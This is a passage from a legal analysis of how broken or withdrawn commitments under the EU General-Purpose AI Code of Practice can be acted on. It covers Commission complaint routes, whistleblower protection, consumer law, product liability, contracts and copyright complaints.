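Withdrawal releases the company from some future commitments. It no longer has to find an external evaluator for its next model or send updates to its Model Report. It also cannot break any more commitments, which might matter if the Commission tried to increase a fine because of such breaches. But leaving in November does not undo the company's breach of the external evaluation commitment for its October model.

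The Commission should not increase a fine merely because a company used its right to leave the Code, but the company's reasons for leaving could count against it. If an internal email said the company was leaving so that it could test its next model less thoroughly, and its testing of that model later proved inadequate, the email would be good evidence that the company acted intentionally.

The company would be better off arranging the missing evaluation, which it could do whether or not it remains a signatory. It could also offer the evaluation to the Commission as a binding commitment under Article 93(3).

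### Has any signatory left?

No signatory appears to have announced that it was leaving the Code or publicly threatened to leave. The only possible cases are the eight companies missing from the Commission's list. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in early February 2026, which matches the older list of 28 plus xAI, so the eight probably disappeared from the list between then and September.

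Besides the three already named, they are AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology and re-inventa. The Commission gives no reason for the change. Some of them may not have been developing general-purpose models, in which case they had no duties under Articles 53 and 55 and so no compliance to demonstrate.

The large developers have moved closer to the Code, at least in public. On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face the same month.

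### Does the right to leave make the commitments weak?

A company that withdraws from the Code is no longer committed to the Code's deadlines and methods, but it must still comply with the Act. The Code itself creates no legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes. These points are the usual reply to the objection that a promise is worth little if a company can drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

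In a parallel case, Twitter (now X) left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Leaving did not exempt it from the Digital Services Act, and the Commission opened proceedings against it under that law in December 2023.

Leaving the Code brings extra scrutiny, which is especially burdensome for a company with several systemic-risk models. William Fry's concern that the legal risk of staying outside makes the Code hardly voluntary seems overstated, since Meta has stayed outside.

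The reply works well for incident reporting, cybersecurity and copyright policies, where the Act imposes its own duty, but fails where the Code goes further than the Act. A company that left could stop publishing summaries of its Framework, or prevent outside evaluators from publishing their findings, without infringing Article 55. The biggest loss would be in testing before release. If the Act does not cover that testing, the Code contains the only EU commitments specifically about isolating an unreleased model, and a company could withdraw from them by letter.

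If several leading developers withdrew, the Code would hardly achieve its objectives. If the AI Office then found it inadequate, the Commission could try to adopt common rules under Article 56(9), from which companies could not withdraw.

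## Can anyone besides the Commission act on a broken commitment?

Others can act when a signatory breaks a commitment, but they usually need more than the breach itself. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission, but they have to allege an infringement of the AI Act. If a provider promised a customer by contract that it would follow the Code, breaking the Code is a breach of that contract. It may also be part of a legal violation if the provider misled consumers by advertising that it follows the Code. In a claim for an injury or for copyright infringement, breaking the Code is only evidence.

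### Routes into the Commission

None of the formal routes is open to someone who can show only that a signatory broke the Code.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Reasons to believe the provider infringed Articles 53 to 55 |
| AI Act Complaint Tool | Anyone | An alleged infringement involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises |
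| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | A possible violation of the Act |
| Qualified alert under Article 90 | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| Request under Article 88(2) | National market surveillance authorities | That they need the Commission's help to do their own work |

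The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to complain under Article 89(2). The complaining company signs a form, states why it counts as a downstream provider and sets out the facts, preferably with documents. A complaint that cites only the Code is not sufficient.

A company can still use a breach of the Code as evidence in a complaint. A company building a medical chatbot might ask a signatory how well its model recognises drug names, and wait two months for an answer that the Code normally requires within 14 days. The complaint should cite Article 53(1)(b) and explain what the company could not understand about the model, or which of its own duties it could not meet, while it waited. The missed deadline would help to show that two months was too long.

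A complaint does not oblige the Commission to open proceedings. If the Commission opens them because of a complaint, Article 6(1) of its Procedural Regulation entitles the complainant to give its views before the case closes. In competition law, a complainant with a legitimate interest can also obtain a formal rejection of the complaint and challenge it in court. The AI Act and the Procedural Regulation do not provide for this.

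Some companies will hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on, because the complaint channel is not anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the provider can see the file when it defends itself.

Authors and consumer groups have no equivalent right. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. If a model provider's crawler ignores an author's opt-out, the author cannot use the tool but can write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative. A newspaper that had built its own chatbot on that provider's model could complain under Article 89(2), even about the provider's copyright policy.

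National authorities can ask the Commission for help under Article 88(2), according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act. An authority investigating a recruitment system, for example, could ask the Commission to obtain information about the underlying model. The authority could not enforce Article 53 or 55 itself, because the Commission has exclusive powers over the chapter containing them.

The scientific panel can issue an alert about a model it suspects is dangerous, even if the provider has kept every commitment. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for it, but does not have to allege an infringement. If a signatory released a model without the external evaluation it had promised, the panel could cite the omission as one reason to suspect a risk.

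### People inside the company

Employees may be the first to know that a company has broken the Code. They can use the Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool, as can contractors, shareholders and managers. The tool launched at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

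The tool accepts reports of "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act, so the AI Office could assess whether a report about the Code pointed to an infringement. Protection against dismissal or other retaliation is a separate issue for the person reporting.

Article 87 of the Act extends the protections of the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. These protections began on 2 August 2026, according to a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute. The guide gives the example of an employee who reports that a systemic-risk model has inadequate cybersecurity, contrary to Article 55.

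Someone who reports only a breach of the Code is less certain to be protected. The Whistleblowing Directive covers acts that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. An employee who learns that the company skipped an external evaluation would be safer explaining why the remaining tests seemed too weak for Article 55, even if that assessment turns out to be wrong.

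### Advertising the Code to consumers

EU consumer law comes closest to treating a breach of the Code as unlawful. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005), a company that breaks a commitment in a code of conduct misleads consumers if:

- the commitment is firm and "capable of being verified"
- the company has indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it
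- the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a subscription.

Breaking a code commitment is a misleading practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive only if it also affects consumers. In *Bankia* (2018), which involved a Spanish code on mortgages, the Court of Justice held that the Directive does not require member states to make codes of conduct legally binding.

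Those rules are established law, but whether they cover the General-Purpose AI Code is open to argument. The first question is whether the Code meets the Directive's definition of a code of conduct, which is an agreement or set of rules that national law does not impose and that governs traders "who undertake to be bound" in relation to particular commercial practices or business sectors. The definition is the same in the text that applies from 27 September 2026.

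The Code probably meets it, because companies choose whether to sign and developing general-purpose models is a business sector. A signatory could object that it never undertook to be bound, since the Commission describes signing as a signal of intent and the Code calls itself a guiding document. But the Code repeatedly says that signatories "commit", and a company's right to withdraw does not make its promise meaningless while it remains a signatory.

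A signatory might also object that the Directive concerns sales to consumers, whereas much of the Code concerns dealings with the AI Office. This objection is stronger against particular claims than against the Code's status as a code of conduct, because the Directive's definition includes codes for whole business sectors. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* reports that the Commission considers even companies' internal codes of conduct relevant under the Directive. On that view, a safety framework that a company publishes and advertises could also be relevant.

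### Which commitments are firm enough?

Pavillon (2012), in *The Interplay Between the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Codes of Conduct*, describes the line between firm and aspirational commitments as blurred. The Code's wording makes the line clearer in some places. In the Copyright chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories make a firm promise when they "commit" to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, but not when they "are encouraged" to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

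The assessments in this table are arguments from the wording, and a court could disagree.

| Promise in the Code | Firm and verifiable? | Would breaking it mislead consumers? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow robots.txt | Yes, crawler logs can show it | Rarely |
| Have a systemic-risk model evaluated externally | Mostly, though there are two exceptions | Possibly, if the company advertises its safety testing |
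| Report a death within 10 days | Yes, from the dates | Unlikely if the report is only slightly late |
| Use "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing outputs | Doubtful | Possibly, if the company advertises them |
| Promote a healthy risk culture | No | Not relevant, because the promise is not firm |

Pavillon discusses the fear that a rule like this discourages companies from joining codes, because someone could challenge them over a technical breach of a detailed provision. The fear is reasonable, since the rule also covers unintentional breaches. The main safeguard is the required effect on consumers. For example, few people would cancel a chatbot subscription because the company sent its Model Report to the AI Office three days late.

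The company must also have told consumers about the Code. A statement on a subscription page that "we follow the EU's AI Code" would count, but the form it sent to the AI Office and the listing of its name on the Commission's website would not. Google's blog post announcing that it would sign is harder to classify, because a post about regulation is not obviously connected with selling a product.

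Business customers cannot use these rules, because the Directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. A companion law, Directive 2006/114/EC, covers misleading advertising between businesses (European Commission, *Unfair commercial practices directive*), but it has no rule on broken codes of conduct. A business would have to show that the advertisement itself was misleading.

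### False claims about signing or testing

Some claims are unlawful whether or not they influence anyone. Annex I of the consumer Directive, part of which Pavillon reproduces, bans falsely claiming to be a signatory to a code of conduct. If the Code counts as a code of conduct, a company that had left it but still called itself a signatory on its sales pages would break this rule. Nobody would need to prove that the company had broken a commitment in the Code.

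xAI is a less clear case, because it signed one chapter. If it advertised itself to consumers simply as a signatory, the statement would be incomplete rather than plainly false. A court would probably ask whether the average consumer would think it had also signed the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Annex I also bans false claims that a public body has approved a product. A signatory can truthfully say that the Commission assessed the Code as adequate, but not that the Commission has approved its model, because signing involves no such approval.

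A consumer might be able to rely on Article 6(1) of the Directive instead of the rule on codes. It prohibits false information about a company's commitments, a product's risks and the results of tests on it, if the information is likely to affect a consumer's decision. A company that advertised an independent safety evaluation that never took place could infringe Article 6(1) even if it had never signed the Code. Under Article 12, a court can require the company to prove such a claim and treat it as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. This would help with promises about security, which outsiders cannot check.

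National law decides whether enforcement runs through courts, authorities or both, but it must give anyone with a legitimate interest, including competitors, a way to act. Courts or authorities can order a company to stop even without proof of loss, intention or negligence. Consumers who suffer harm can seek compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

A signatory would find it hard to argue that only the AI Office may judge whether it kept its commitments, because Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves other EU consumer protection rules unaffected. And a consumer court would be deciding whether the company misled people, not enforcing Article 55.

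### Representative actions by consumer organisations

Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws in the Representative Actions Directive (EU) 2020/1828. Consumer organisations designated by a member state can ask a court to stop an infringement of a listed law that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. They can also seek redress for groups of consumers where EU or national law provides a remedy.

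A breach of the Code alone cannot support an action under the AI Act, because the Code is not on the list. The organisation would have to prove an infringement of the Act, using the broken commitment as evidence. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is also on the list. If a signatory advertised external testing to subscribers but skipped it, the organisation could rely on that Directive and avoid the dispute about what Article 55 requires.

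A provider could also object to an action based directly on Article 55. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to "supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models, so the provider could argue that no national court may do so at a consumer organisation's request. The organisation could reply that Article 110 covers the whole Act, including that chapter, and that Article 88 only divides work between public authorities. The organisation's reading seems better, because the provider's would exclude general-purpose models from Article 110 without express wording.

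Compensation would be harder to obtain than an order to stop, because the AI Act does not itself give consumers a right to damages. The organisation would need another legal basis, such as consumer, product liability or national tort law.

### Injuries and product liability

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data not used professionally. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

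A general-purpose model probably counts as software, or as a component of the chatbot or other product that contains it. The model's provider could then be liable alongside the company that built the product. Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive for the July break-in, because companies cannot bring claims under it, and because any product involved was on the market before the new rules applied.

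A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Breaking the Code does not automatically make a product defective. If a signatory omitted a promised safeguard and a user suffered an injury it was meant to prevent, the promise would be evidence of the safety people were entitled to expect, especially if the company had advertised it. Evidence that the signatory submitted its Model Report late would show almost nothing about the injury.

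Whether a provider breached the Code or the Act also affects the burden of proof. Under Article 10, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage suffered. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it does not trigger the presumption. Breaching Article 55 of the Act might, but a provider could argue that Article 55 regulates how companies manage large-scale risks and does not set product safety requirements.

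The Code may be most useful to injured people as a source of documents, since a signatory will have a Framework, Model Reports and records of its safety decisions. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

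The leniency in the European Commission's Guidelines does not extend to these claims, because the Guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". The date on which a model counts as placed on the market can also differ. The Commission treats an updated version of an old model as the same model under the AI Act, but a recital to the Product Liability Directive treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market.

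### Promises in contracts

Signing the Code does not create a contract between a provider and its customers. But if a provider has promised in a customer's contract to follow the Code, breaking a commitment is also a breach of contract under ordinary contract law, and the customer does not have to prove an infringement of the Act. National law and the agreement determine the remedy. A business that wants a contractual right to an answer within 14 days, for instance, would need to put that deadline in its own agreement.

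The wording of the promise matters:

- If a provider warrants that it "is a signatory", the statement stays true when it breaks a commitment and becomes false when it withdraws.
- If it warrants that it "complies with the Code", any broken commitment can be a breach.
- If it warrants that it "complies with the AI Act", a broken commitment is only evidence.

A hospital might agree to use a model on condition that the provider follows the Safety and Security chapter for three years. If the provider withdrew from the Code after one year, it would still owe the hospital two more years of following the chapter. Customers could therefore be better placed than the AI Office to enforce the Code's commitments that go beyond the Act. But the hospital would usually have to prove a loss to obtain damages, and the provider may have capped its liability.

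Consumers may have a contractual claim even without a special clause in their contract. Under the Digital Content Directive (EU) 2019/770, a digital service must be fit for its normal purposes. If there is no relevant technical standard, a court assessing fitness considers any applicable "sector-specific industry codes of conduct". A subscriber could argue that the General-Purpose AI Code is one. The company could reply that independent experts drafted it for a regulator, and that most of its measures do not describe the service a subscriber receives. Even if the court agreed with the subscriber, the breach would only be evidence that the service was unfit.

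### Copyright holders

Rights holders have one way to act on a broken commitment without alleging that any law was infringed. Under Measure 1.5, signatories to the Copyright chapter must let affected rights holders complain electronically about "non-compliance of Signatories with their commitments". The complaint goes to the signatory itself, which promises to deal with it diligently and within a reasonable time unless it is manifestly unfounded or repeats one the signatory has already answered.

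The company itself decides the complaint, and the Code provides no compensation. A signatory that ignored a well-documented complaint would break a second commitment. The complainant could send the correspondence to the AI Office as evidence that the company was not implementing its copyright policy.

A rights holder who wants damages or an order against copying has to sue under copyright law. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI in 2024, before the Code existed, and did not need the Code to prove infringement. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs that its models had memorised and ChatGPT could reproduce.

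A broken commitment could help a rights holder in a dispute about opt-outs. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use "in an appropriate manner". If a signatory's crawler ignored robots.txt, the rights holder would still have to show that the file reserved the rights in question. But the signatory would struggle to argue that robots.txt was an unsuitable way to reserve them, because it had promised to follow robots.txt for that purpose.

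Keeping the commitment is no defence to infringement either. Measure 1.3 preserves authors' right to opt out by other appropriate means, and leaves copyright law fully applicable to data that a signatory obtains from someone else's crawler. A company could therefore follow robots.txt and still infringe copyright by training on a dataset that another company collected in breach of authors' opt-outs.
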